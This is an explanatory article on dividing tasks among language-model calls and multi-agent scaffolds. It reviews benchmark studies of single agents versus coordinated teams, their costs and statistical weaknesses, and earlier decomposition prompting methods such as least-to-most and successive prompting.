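# Task decomposition and multi-agent scaffolds in language-model systems

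## What it means to divide a task among model calls

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A person with a hard task can give the model the whole task at once, or divide it and give the parts to many separate runs of the model. Researchers call dividing the task *decomposition*. If the runs can also act, for instance by searching the web or editing files, people call the result a multi-agent system. Companies now build research assistants and programming tools this way. It is still an open question when dividing a task works better than giving all of it to one run of the same model.

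### Calls, agents and scaffolds

A model call is one input and the one output that follows it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so something outside it has to put the information each call needs into the input. A chat feels continuous only because a program sends the earlier conversation back in with every new message.

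Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers charge by the token, and token counts are the usual measure of cost. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. This limit covers the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes along the way. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's larger models of mid-2026 and 200,000 for several others. *What Claude's 1M Token Context Window Unlocks for Developers*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or ten novels.

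A text that fits in the context window may still be too long for the model to use well. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot. When a long session nears the limit, the common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. The model then continues without any details the summary left out.

A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, that the model can use by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the next call's input. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the history so far. One agent's work may involve dozens of model calls, but they all build on a single growing history. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025)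 therefore counts an agent working alone as one locus of reasoning, even if it uses tools and criticises its own work.

The scaffold is the program around the model. It determines what input each call receives, which tools the model has and what happens to the output. Many people call the same thing a "harness", but usage is inconsistent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), "scaffolding" covers only the assembly of the agent before the first prompt arrives, and "harness" covers everything after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its staff asked people at a machine-learning conference what the words meant and got differing explanations.

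The same model can score differently under different scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports experiments that ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, under four scaffolds. Within each configuration, scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average costs. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain, but better performance could also raise the cost, since an agent that reaches more levels has more to play and so uses more tokens.

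The same doubt applies to any claim that dividing a task helped. Resolving it requires a single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent doing the whole task with the same model and tools. It also requires an equal-budget comparison, in which the divided and undivided systems are allowed the same amount of computation.

### Reasoning, repetition and decomposition

Suppose someone wants the names of all board members of sixty technology companies, and which of them sit on more than one of the boards. (The number sixty is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses a similar question as its example.) Three different techniques could improve on simply asking a model, and writers often conflate them.

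One is to have the model reason step by step inside a single call. Chain-of-thought prompting does this by showing the model worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) traces this technique to work published the same year. A plain instruction to think step by step can have a similar effect. On the board question, the model would list each company's directors in turn, then look for repeated names. The work has stages, but each stage can draw on all the earlier ones, and they all use up the same context window.

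Another way is to attempt the same task several times and choose among the answers. Self-consistency, also from 2022, samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the answer that most of them reach. A scaffold can instead use a verifier, which is anything that can check whether work is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model acting as reviewer. For the board question, five calls would each receive all sixty companies, and a vote or a verifier would determine which list to keep.

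Decomposition proper gives different calls different subtasks. For example, sixty calls could each handle one company, without attempting the original question, and one more call could compare the lists.

Repetition and decomposition are easy to confuse because both can mean running many calls at once. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, groups them under "parallelization" but calls repetition "voting" and decomposition "sectioning". Anthropic also distinguishes the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 75% of the time, three attempts yield at least one success about 98% of the time but three successes only 42% of the time. Repetition needs only one success, provided something can recognise the good answer, while a divided task usually needs every piece to be right.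 With sixty companies and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the full list is correct about 55% of the time if nobody checks it. Dividing a task helps only if the pieces are enough easier than the whole to make up for this, or if something catches the mistakes.

The borders between decomposition and other prompting techniques are not perfectly sharp. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 58 text-based prompting techniques, puts thought generation, decomposition and "ensembling" (combining several answers to one problem) in separate families. But it also notes that a chain of thought often breaks a problem down by itself, and it classes as decomposition one technique that asks for a plan and its execution in a single prompt. For the failures that matter in larger systems, the useful test is whether the pieces run in separate calls, because only then can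 one piece lack something that another contained.

### Five ways of connecting calls

In a fixed sequence, which practitioners call prompt chaining, a programmer sets the order of the calls in advance, and each call's output becomes part of the next call's input. On the board question, one call lists the sixty companies, a second fills in the directors and a third looks for names that recur. Ordinary code can run between the calls, for example to check that the list has sixty entries before the second call begins. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow because code written beforehand determines the path, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps.

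Independent workers have no contact with each other. Each gets one company, all of them run at once, and a program joins their outputs. Kim and colleagues study a strict version in which the program only concatenates the outputs, with no comparison or vote. That would produce a long list of directors without identifying shared members. Adding a comparison helps, but a simple name match would still miss a director whom one worker listed as "Robert Lee" and another as "Bob Lee".

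With a coordinator and subagents, by contrast, an agent decides on the pieces during the work. The coordinator, also called an orchestrator, lead agent or manager, divides the task, starts a subagent for each piece and combines what they return. If the results lack directors for three companies, it can have a subagent search again, and if it notices the two Lees, it can start another to find out whether they are the same man. Each subagent works in its own context window. In the coding system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, every invocation starts with an empty message history, so a subagent's only information about its task is its brief, the text that describes its piece. Subagents may start their own subagents, and the recursion depth is the number of levels that may do so.

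Peer agents exchange messages without a coordinator. In Kim and colleagues' version, every agent can write to every other, and they discuss in rounds until they reach consensus. The worker who found "Robert Lee" would announce the name, and the worker who found "Bob" would reply. Sixty agents form 1,770 possible pairs, while a coordinator with sixty subagents has only sixty links.

A mixed design keeps the coordinator but lets some subagents talk directly to each other. The coordinator would assign the companies, and the two subagents with a Lee on their lists would resolve the matter directly.

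Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared a single agent with all of these arrangements except the fixed sequence. In the table, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the maximum number of steps each may take. The coordinator runs for *r* rounds, peers hold *d* rounds of discussion, and the mixture adds *p* rounds of peer messages to the coordinator's *r*. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team took, as a percentage of the single agent's turns.

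| Arrangement | Name used by Kim and colleagues | Model calls grow with | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | single-agent | *k* | 0% |
| Independent workers | independent | *nk* | 58% |
| Peers | decentralized | *dnk* | 263% |
| Coordinator with subagents | centralized | *rnk* | 285% |
| Mixture | hybrid | (*r* + *p*)*nk* | 515% |

The strongest models in these tests were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so the percentages may well differ for current models. The number of calls grows with any model, because each extra round of discussion adds calls for every agent that takes part.

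### Why divide, and what it costs

One reason to divide a task is that the material exceeds what a single call handles well. If each company's filings came to 50,000 tokens, sixty companies would need three million, three times the largest context window Anthropic offers. A subagent can read one company's filings and return a dozen names, which leaves the coordinator with a few pages to compare. Anthropic similarly describes its subagents as a way of compressing a large body of material. Division can also help when everything fits in one call. Anthropic's guide to building agents reports that models generally do better on a task with several considerations when each consideration gets its own call.

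The other reason is time. If looking up one company's board takes two minutes, sixty lookups take two hours one after another and about two minutes in parallel. Anthropic says that its multi-agent system found the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, while a single agent, searching one step at a time, failed. This is one example, chosen by Anthropic, and it suits the method unusually well because each board can be looked up independently of the others.

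These gains come with three drawbacks that no arrangement removes entirely. The first is that context gets lost. A single agent has its whole history available until compaction, whereas a team has to condense what it knows into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss and extra effort a "coordination tax". For example, a subagent might see that a company announced a new board last week but leave it out because its brief asked for the names in the annual report.

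Errors also accumulate. In a fixed sequence, a company missing from the opening list stays missing through every later call, and when workers run independently, nothing checks for a wrong name. A coordinator can catch some of these errors, but it can also spread its own. If it assigns only fifty-seven of the companies, the answer will be incomplete even if all fifty-seven subagents do perfect work.

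Dividing a task also adds coordination work, which consists of writing briefs, waiting for the slowest worker and reconciling results that disagree. This work is most of a burden when the pieces depend on each other. In June 2025 Anthropic judged multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or have many dependencies between them, and it put most coding tasks in that group. In the board question, the lookups can be done separately, but finding who sits on two boards requires seeing the lists together.

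### From prompts to trained systems

In 2022, methods for dividing a task relied on prompting. Huang and Chang's survey of that year lists least-to-most prompting, which has a model break a problem into subproblems and solve them in order, decomposed prompting, which sends subproblems to specialised prompts, and successive prompting, which picks the next simple question after seeing the last answer. In 2023, a method named Recursion-of-Thought trained a model to pass a hard subproblem to a fresh call and use the answer in its own reasoning. Frameworks that gave agents roles appeared the same year. MetaGPT assigned agents the roles of product manager, architect and engineer in a simulated software company, and AutoGen let programmers define agents and set up conversations among them. Work on such frameworks continued through 2024. By the end of that year, Anthropic reported that the most successful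 of the dozens of teams it had worked with used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks. Its own research system, which uses a coordinator and parallel subagents, followed in 2025. Since late 2025, new work has gone in two directions. Recursive language models can start further calls on parts of their own input, and other systems use models that developers have trained to delegate, whereas earlier systems relied on instructions in a prompt.

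## Deciding whether a task should be divided

The easiest first step is to measure how well a single agent performs the task. If it performs well, dividing the task may not be worthwhile, because there is little left to gain. If there is room for improvement, the next step is to check whether the parts can be done without each other's results and whether they draw on different material.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison relevant to both points. The 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Many pages still quote an earlier version, which covered 180. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

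### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team (independent workers, peers, a coordinator with subagents, and a mixture) on six benchmarks, using nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The scores below are the share of tasks completed, averaged over models. Scores marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes reported in the paper.

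| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | With a coordinator | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | research questions for an entry-level analyst | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.631 (coordinator) | about 0.55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | questions whose answers lie across several web pages | 0.318 | about 0.32 | 0.347 (peers) | about 0.21 (independent) |
| Workbench | office work such as email and calendars | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 (peers) | about 0.56 (independent) |
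| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.350 (independent) | 0.278 (coordinator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in real software | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.511 (mixture) | 0.444 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.346 (mixture) | 0.170 (independent) |

A coordinator raised the score on Finance-Agent by 28 points, which is the often-quoted relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, every kind of team scored more than 20 points below the single agent. On the other four benchmarks, the best team scored within about 4 points of the single agent, above or below. The average relative change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%, so the average is almost useless for predicting the result on a particular task.

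The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task is worth 5 points and the 95% interval around a typical score extends about 20 points each way. The number of models on these two benchmarks is eight in the text but nine in the results table, and the published averages can be reproduced only by including the ninth, Gemini 3 Flash.

A bigger difficulty is that the systems did not have equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum total number of iterations by giving each team member fewer steps and the lone agent more, but the limits in their appendix do not fit that description. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three subagents with 3 steps each in up to 5 rounds could take 45, and three peers could take 27. Actual use also differed, averaging 7.2 turns for the single agent, 27.7 with a coordinator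 and 44.3 for the mixture. The overheads of 58% to 515% come from these turn counts.

The paper also reports equal budgets of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Yet it reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 21.5 with a coordinator, although the two succeeded almost equally often. The system with a coordinator must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, even if both used the same number of reasoning tokens.

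*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine multi-agent studies, rates these budgets as only approximately matched and proposes a rule for such cases. A multi-agent gain counts only if the baseline used at least as many resources, and a loss counts if the baseline used no more. By that rule, the PlanCraft losses count, because the teams did worse with more turns. The Finance-Agent gain is less certain, because nobody knows what a single agent would have scored with four times as many steps.

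### Why the finance questions gained and the crafting tasks lost

In a shortened PlanCraft trace from Kim and colleagues, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moved the blocks onto the grid and crafted the wall. Under a coordinator, one subagent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. But the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed its own agent, and the other agents just added messages and turns.

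In the finance example, the single agent searched the web for news of a merger, then company filings, and spent turns three to seven following one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. The coordinator gave regulation and news to one subagent, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combined their findings. No subagent had to wait for another, and each read different documents.

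These traces were chosen as illustrations, and no experiment in the study varied a task's structure while holding its difficulty fixed. The study does give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have nearly equal scores, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain their opposite results. The study also claims that teams stop helping above a score of about 0.40. That claim is partly circular, because the score depends partly on how badly teams did on the benchmark. It also fits the study's own data poorly, since Finance-Agent, just above that threshold, gained the most from teams, while SWE-bench Verified, at 0.255, lost slightly.

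Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a more exact form of the requirement that pieces draw on different material. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X*_shared what every agent sees, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ what each agent alone sees. Suppose the private material says nothing about the answer beyond what the shared material already says:

*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*_shared) = 0

When agents all have the same information, as they do when they receive the same prompt, their messages to each other cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help by using more computation, but a single agent can use more computation too.

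However, agents with different material must also be able to combine it correctly. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's examples, three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two bits give no clue to the answer, so the agents must combine all three. Language models can fail at this step. In an experiment with an open-weight model, agents that debated with split evidence scored below chance on four-option questions.

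Some subtasks look separate but share a constraint. If three subagents plan a trip's flights, hotels and meals under one budget, each could make a sensible choice and together they could overspend. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4 often satisfied single constraints but produced an acceptable full plan only 0.6% of the time. Reasoning models later reached about 10%, and adding external verifiers raised the best reported figure to about 65%. These results concern joint constraints in general rather than the effect of dividing a task, but a subagent that cannot see the other constraints will find it harder to satisfy them all.

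### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's score. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline and measures of coordination such as overhead. The best-known result is a threshold. In the equation, the number of agents has a small positive coefficient of 0.040, and its interaction with the baseline has a coefficient of −0.236. The two effects cancel at

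baseline = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

in standardised units, which the authors convert to a single-agent score of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should hurt. The reasoning is plausible: a team pays for coordination however good its members are, while a stronger agent leaves fewer failures to repair.

The evidence for the exact figure of 45% is weak. The 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing could lie well to either side of 45%. Configurations on the same benchmark also resemble each other, and after a correction for this, the interaction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The paper still calls saturation its most robust finding, because the coefficient for the baseline itself remained significant after the correction. But that coefficient means only that systems of every kind score higher on tasks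 where a single agent scores higher.

The paper also tests the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicts whether a team will do better or worse than the single agent in 15. However, each test compares the single agent with the best of four teams. With only 20 tasks per score, the best of four will often beat the single agent by luck, and a person using the rule has to choose a team in advance. The results table includes a ninth model, which brings the total to 18 combinations. When only the coordinator is compared with the single agent, the nine combinations with baselines below 45% show five gains, two ties and two losses, while the nine at 45% or above are all losses. The evidence that dividing a task hurts when the baseline is high is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps when the baseline is low.

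The other reported pattern is a penalty on tasks with many tools, and the evidence for it is weaker still. The study has only one tool count for each of its six benchmarks, ranging from 2 to 16, so it can't separate the effect of tool count from other differences between the benchmarks. The coefficient for this pattern (−0.096) loses significance under the same correction (p = 0.205). It applies to the product of tool count and efficiency, and the single agent is the most efficient system. Taken by itself, a negative value therefore means that the single agent's advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows, which is the opposite of the reported penalty. The scores don't fit a simple penalty either. Compared with a single agent, peers did slightly better on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and a coordinator did clearly worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

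### What the equation can predict

To test the equation, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the scores of the rest. The predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores (cross-validated R² = 0.373), compared with 36% for an equation with only capability, tools and agents. The coordination measures add so little partly because Kim and colleagues gave each measure one fixed value per arrangement on all six benchmarks, so the measures do little more than label the arrangements.

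The study's equation identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a version based on capability alone. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already been fitted to other results on the same kinds of task. The 87% does not measure the chance that dividing a new task will help, or the accuracy of the predicted scores.

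A harder test used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation ranked the mixture first for all three, with a predicted score of 0.560, but the mixture scored only 0.39 to 0.44. The best team for each model had either a coordinator or peers, and scored 0.48 to 0.50. The results better supported the idea that returns fall as the baseline rises. GPT-5.2, with a baseline of 0.45, gained 3 points from its best team, while the two Gemini models, with baselines of 0.36 and 0.34, gained 14 points each.

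Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. A stronger model usually raises the single-agent baseline, so a team that was worth using last year may not be now, and the baseline needs measuring again whenever the model changes.

Limits on team size may also depend on the system's design. Kim and colleagues estimate from their averages that the number of turns grows as 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents, or about 69 turns for six. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such diminishing returns to agents having to read too much. Agents in its system publish findings to a shared store and use their peers' citations to identify the important ones. The paper reports continued gains up to 128 agents.

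### A test on customer service

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on conversations in which a model played airline, retail and telecom customers. They registered their plan in advance and used six small or mid-sized models, four of them from newer generations than the original study's. The multi-agent team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. It could use up to four times as many output tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation.

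Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the basic checks for a working system. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve and tied in one. The rule predicts a gain when the single agent's success rate is below 45%. Only two combinations were clearly below that threshold, and in those the team lowered the success rate from 34% to 12% and from 33% to 19%. Without the token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and stayed 10 points behind in the other.

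The team was at a disadvantage because its coordinator planned changes to the database without seeing the tool definitions. The database agent carried out only a quarter of those orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. They did test a single agent that followed the same cycle of planning and review in one context window, under the same token limit. It scored 36%, compared with the team's 12%. The loss therefore came from splitting the work or from the information lost in the split, not from the planning procedure. The setting is also poorly suited to division, because customers reveal what they want turn by turn and nobody can lay out the pieces beforehand.

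Yang and Shi also point out a statistical trap in the evidence for any such threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team both truly solve half of all tasks, and each attempts 20. If the single agent happens to solve 8, its baseline is 40% and the team appears to gain 10 points on average. If it happens to solve 12, the baseline is 60% and the team appears to lose 10. Gains then seem to fall as baselines rise, though nothing real has changed. In general the measured slope tends towards

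λβ − (1 − λ)

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences and not chance. With no true effect and λ = 0.8, the slope would still be −0.2. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability on the other two domains. The resulting slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which leaves open whether gains really decline as models improve.

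### Weighing gain against cost

A team is worth its extra cost if an additional correct result is worth more than

(*c*_team − *c*_single) / (*p*_team − *p*_single)

where *c* is the cost of one run and *p* the probability that it succeeds. Two invented tasks show how this works together with the structure of the task.

A health insurer wants a table of what 40 hospitals charge for a hip replacement, using each hospital's published price file. On 100 past tables, a single agent gets every entry right 35% of the time, at $2 a table. Dividing the task looks promising because the files are long, no hospital's price depends on another's, and a coordinator needs only 40 numbers back. A coordinator with subagents gets 60% of the tables right at $8 each, while a single agent allowed to spend the same $8 gets 40%. With 100 tables per system, chance could produce a difference of about 14 points, so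 the 20-point gap is probably real. The divided system costs $6 more per table than the $2 agent and gets 25 more tables right per 100, so each additional correct table costs $24. If a clerk needs an hour to correct a wrong table, the insurer should probably divide the task.

A school needs a new timetable after a teacher leaves. A single agent produces one without clashes 60% of the time, for $1. Moving one class changes which rooms and teachers are free for all the others, so subagents working on separate year groups would keep invalidating each other's plans. An optimistic estimate for a coordinator with subagents is a 65% success rate, at $3.85 if cost rises in line with the 285% overhead. Each additional good timetable would cost $2.85 / 0.05, or $57. A short program can check for clashes, so the school can instead rerun the single agent whenever the check fails. If the attempts are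 independent, allowing one retry raises the success rate to 84% at an average cost of $1.40, so the school has no reason to divide the task.

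## Cutting a problem into ordered subproblems

A task that covers sixty boards of directors or forty hospital price files can be divided into independent pieces. In many other problems, each step depends on the answer to the previous one. For example, to work out how many trips fit into an hour, you first have to find out how long one trip takes. These steps can't run in parallel, so dividing the problem saves no time, and any gain has to come from each step being easier than the whole problem.

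Researchers developed the main methods for these problems in 2022 and 2023 on models that have since been replaced, so the scores are out of date. They still help to show which problems suit the approach, because one method, with the same model, gained more than 80 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on another.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) describe least-to-most prompting in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They borrowed the name from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a progressive series of prompts. The first prompt gives the model a few worked examples of dividing a problem, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of easier subproblems. A second prompt gives it worked examples of solving, followed by the first subproblem. The program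 appends the model's answer to this prompt, adds the next subproblem and calls the model again. The original problem comes last, when the prompt already contains the answers it depends on. The method requires no training.

One of the benchmarks was SCAN, in which a model translates commands in a tiny artificial language into sequences of actions. To illustrate the method, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, divide the command "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In SCAN, "around" means turning and acting four times over, and the translations use a shorthand in which `* 4` stands for four repetitions. The prompt for dividing has eight examples and the prompt for translating has fourteen. After the call that divides the command, five more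 calls translate it:

| Command | Correct translation | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| look right | `TURN_RIGHT + LOOK` | the examples |
| look around right | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4` | "look right" |
| look around right thrice | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3` | "look around right" |
| walk twice | `WALK * 2` | the examples |
| the whole command | `(TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3 + WALK * 2` | the two lines above |

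An ordinary script expands the last line into 26 actions. None of the fourteen translation examples produces more than eight actions, but the model has to work out only one new thing in each call.

Zhou and colleagues compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Besides SCAN, the tasks were joining the last letters of the words in a list, answering questions about numbers in a passage (DROP) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). For SCAN, they held out the longest action sequences for testing. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

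| Task | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 6 words | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| Last letters, 8 words | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| Last letters, 10 words | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
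| GSM8K, 2 steps | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, 3 steps | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K, 4 steps | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K, 5 or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

On SCAN, the chain-of-thought prompt contained the same fourteen translation examples, so the 83-point gain came from dividing the command and making additional calls. All 13 remaining errors arose in translation. In one, the model correctly translated "run around right" into four repetitions, but then produced nine instead of twelve for "run around right thrice".

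In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Each subproblem adds one word to the list. A longer prompt does not explain this method's advantage over chain-of-thought prompting, which still reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists when given eight worked examples instead of two. However, each answer builds on the previous one, so errors carry forward. On one eight-word list, the model wrote "yettar" instead of "yettr" at the fifth word and copied the extra letter into every later answer.

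The GSM8K gain is small and may not come from dividing the problem. The prompt held a single two-step example, and the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in one reply, which is close to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues wrote separate prompts for dividing and solving, with several examples each, least-to-most scored 68.0% and chain-of-thought 68.6%. In an early draft of the paper, one worked example in that chain-of-thought prompt lacked its final step. Correcting it raised the chain-of-thought score from 62.8% to 68.6%, a larger change than the difference between the two methods.

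### When the cut is the hard part

SCAN has about twenty words, about twenty grammar rules and a fixed order of precedence, so dividing a command is much like dividing an arithmetic expression at its brackets. A list of words is even easier to divide. Zhou and colleagues suggest that decomposition also helped on DROP because most of its questions are trivial to divide.

Nothing comparable determines where to divide a maths problem. In one of the GSM8K examples, Pam is half Rena's age, and in ten years Rena will be five years older than Pam. The useful subquestion is how much older Rena is now, but a solver who asks it has already noticed that the ten years don't matter and has solved most of the problem.

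Zhou and colleagues found that when a person wrote the subproblems by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They didn't find this surprising, because people who know how to divide a maths problem into parts they can solve have essentially solved it. The improvement therefore partly reflects the person's understanding, and it shows that the model's weakness is in choosing the subproblems.

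"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that prompts that show a model how to divide a problem rarely transfer between domains. Examples of dividing maths problems do not teach a model to divide "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which depends on knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Each kind of question needs new examples, and even within maths the examples may not carry over to harder problems.

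Drozdov and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Zhou's, found that this takes more work when the language is more realistic. Their task was to translate English questions into database queries, using a benchmark called CFQ. Dividing a sentence now required grammatical analysis, and no single prompt could hold examples of all the vocabulary, which includes more than 50 database types and relations. The translation of a phrase also depended on the sentence it was in. For example, "art director" could become a link between a person and a particular film in one query and a type of person in another.

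Dynamic least-to-most prompting uses a series of prompts to parse each sentence into a tree. A program then matches the tree against a pool of 1,000 solved examples and picks 4 to 35 relevant ones. The model translates a series of complete sentences of growing complexity, such as "What was produced by an art director", so each phrase keeps its context. With code-davinci-002, this scored 95.0% on CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which was trained on the full data.

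On a sample of 500 questions, the method scored 94.4% and chain-of-thought scored 87.2%. Extra computation does not explain the result, because the chain-of-thought baseline took a vote among 16 outputs and needed more than twice as long. But the gain of 7 points is far below the 83-point gain on SCAN, and the method required separate prompts for finding subclauses, noun phrases and verb phrases.

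### A separate prompt for each skill

In least-to-most prompting, the same examples have to teach the model to solve every subproblem. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each kind of subproblem its own handler. A handler can be a prompt with its own examples, a tool such as a search engine, or another prompt that divides the work further. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the controlling model sends the name to a handler that splits text into words, sends each word to one that finds a letter by position, and sends "J" and "R" to one that joins them. As in a software library, a programmer can test or replace one handler without changing the others.

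GPT-3 often failed to find the letter at a given position in a word, even with many examples. Khot and colleagues divided that subproblem again, so that one handler listed the letters with their positions and another picked the right entry. They also wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure for a single call. The separate handlers were more accurate and stayed near 100% on longer lists of words, while the single prompt got worse. Since the procedure was the same, the advantage came from handling the steps separately, with more room for examples of each.

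Handlers can also fetch information that the model lacks. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the system first searches for the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then for that company's home country, Germany. A search on the original question might not find a page about Mack Rides. On three sets of such questions, Khot and colleagues' system beat a single search in every setting except one, where the two were about equal.

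One of the paper's gains came from better answer extraction rather than from dividing a problem. On GSM8K, adding a handler that only extracted the final answer from a finished chain of thought raised the score from 36% to 50.6%. The usual method looked for a fixed phrase such as "answer is" and missed answers that the model had worded differently.

### Writing the questions in advance or along the way

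Least-to-most prompting fixes the list of subproblems before solving any of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as

{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} = *G*(*p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the original problem and *G* the step that divides it. The alternative is to choose each subproblem after seeing the earlier answers *a*:

*p*ᵢ = *G*(*p*₀, *p*₁, *a*₁, …, *p*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, took the second approach. Their example question is who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football match. The model's first question is how long each field goal in that half was, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. Its next questions are which is largest and who kicked the 42-yard goal, and it stops when it has the name. A list of questions written in advance could have left a blank for the distance,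 but it would not have included a question for a tie between two kickers, which a model could add once it had the distances.

On DROP with GPT-J, a small open model, successive prompting scored 31.9 F1 (a measure of overlap with the right answer), and chain-of-thought scored 27.6. Without a calculator for counting and sorting, successive prompting scored 29.9, so the calculator accounted for nearly half of the gain. The method also retrieved examples from an index separately for each simple question, so the model could see relevant examples that had little in common with the original question.

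In 2022, Press and colleagues proposed a similar method called self-ask, in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it and repeats this until it can answer the original question. They had noticed that GPT-3 models could often answer two questions separately but not combine the answers. A model might correctly name a book's author and give that author's birth year, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this compositionality gap as the share of examples on which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. It found the gap in newer models too, including Llama 3. However, those tests required an immediate answer. A model that can reason before answering can write down the author's name first, as self-ask prompts it to do.

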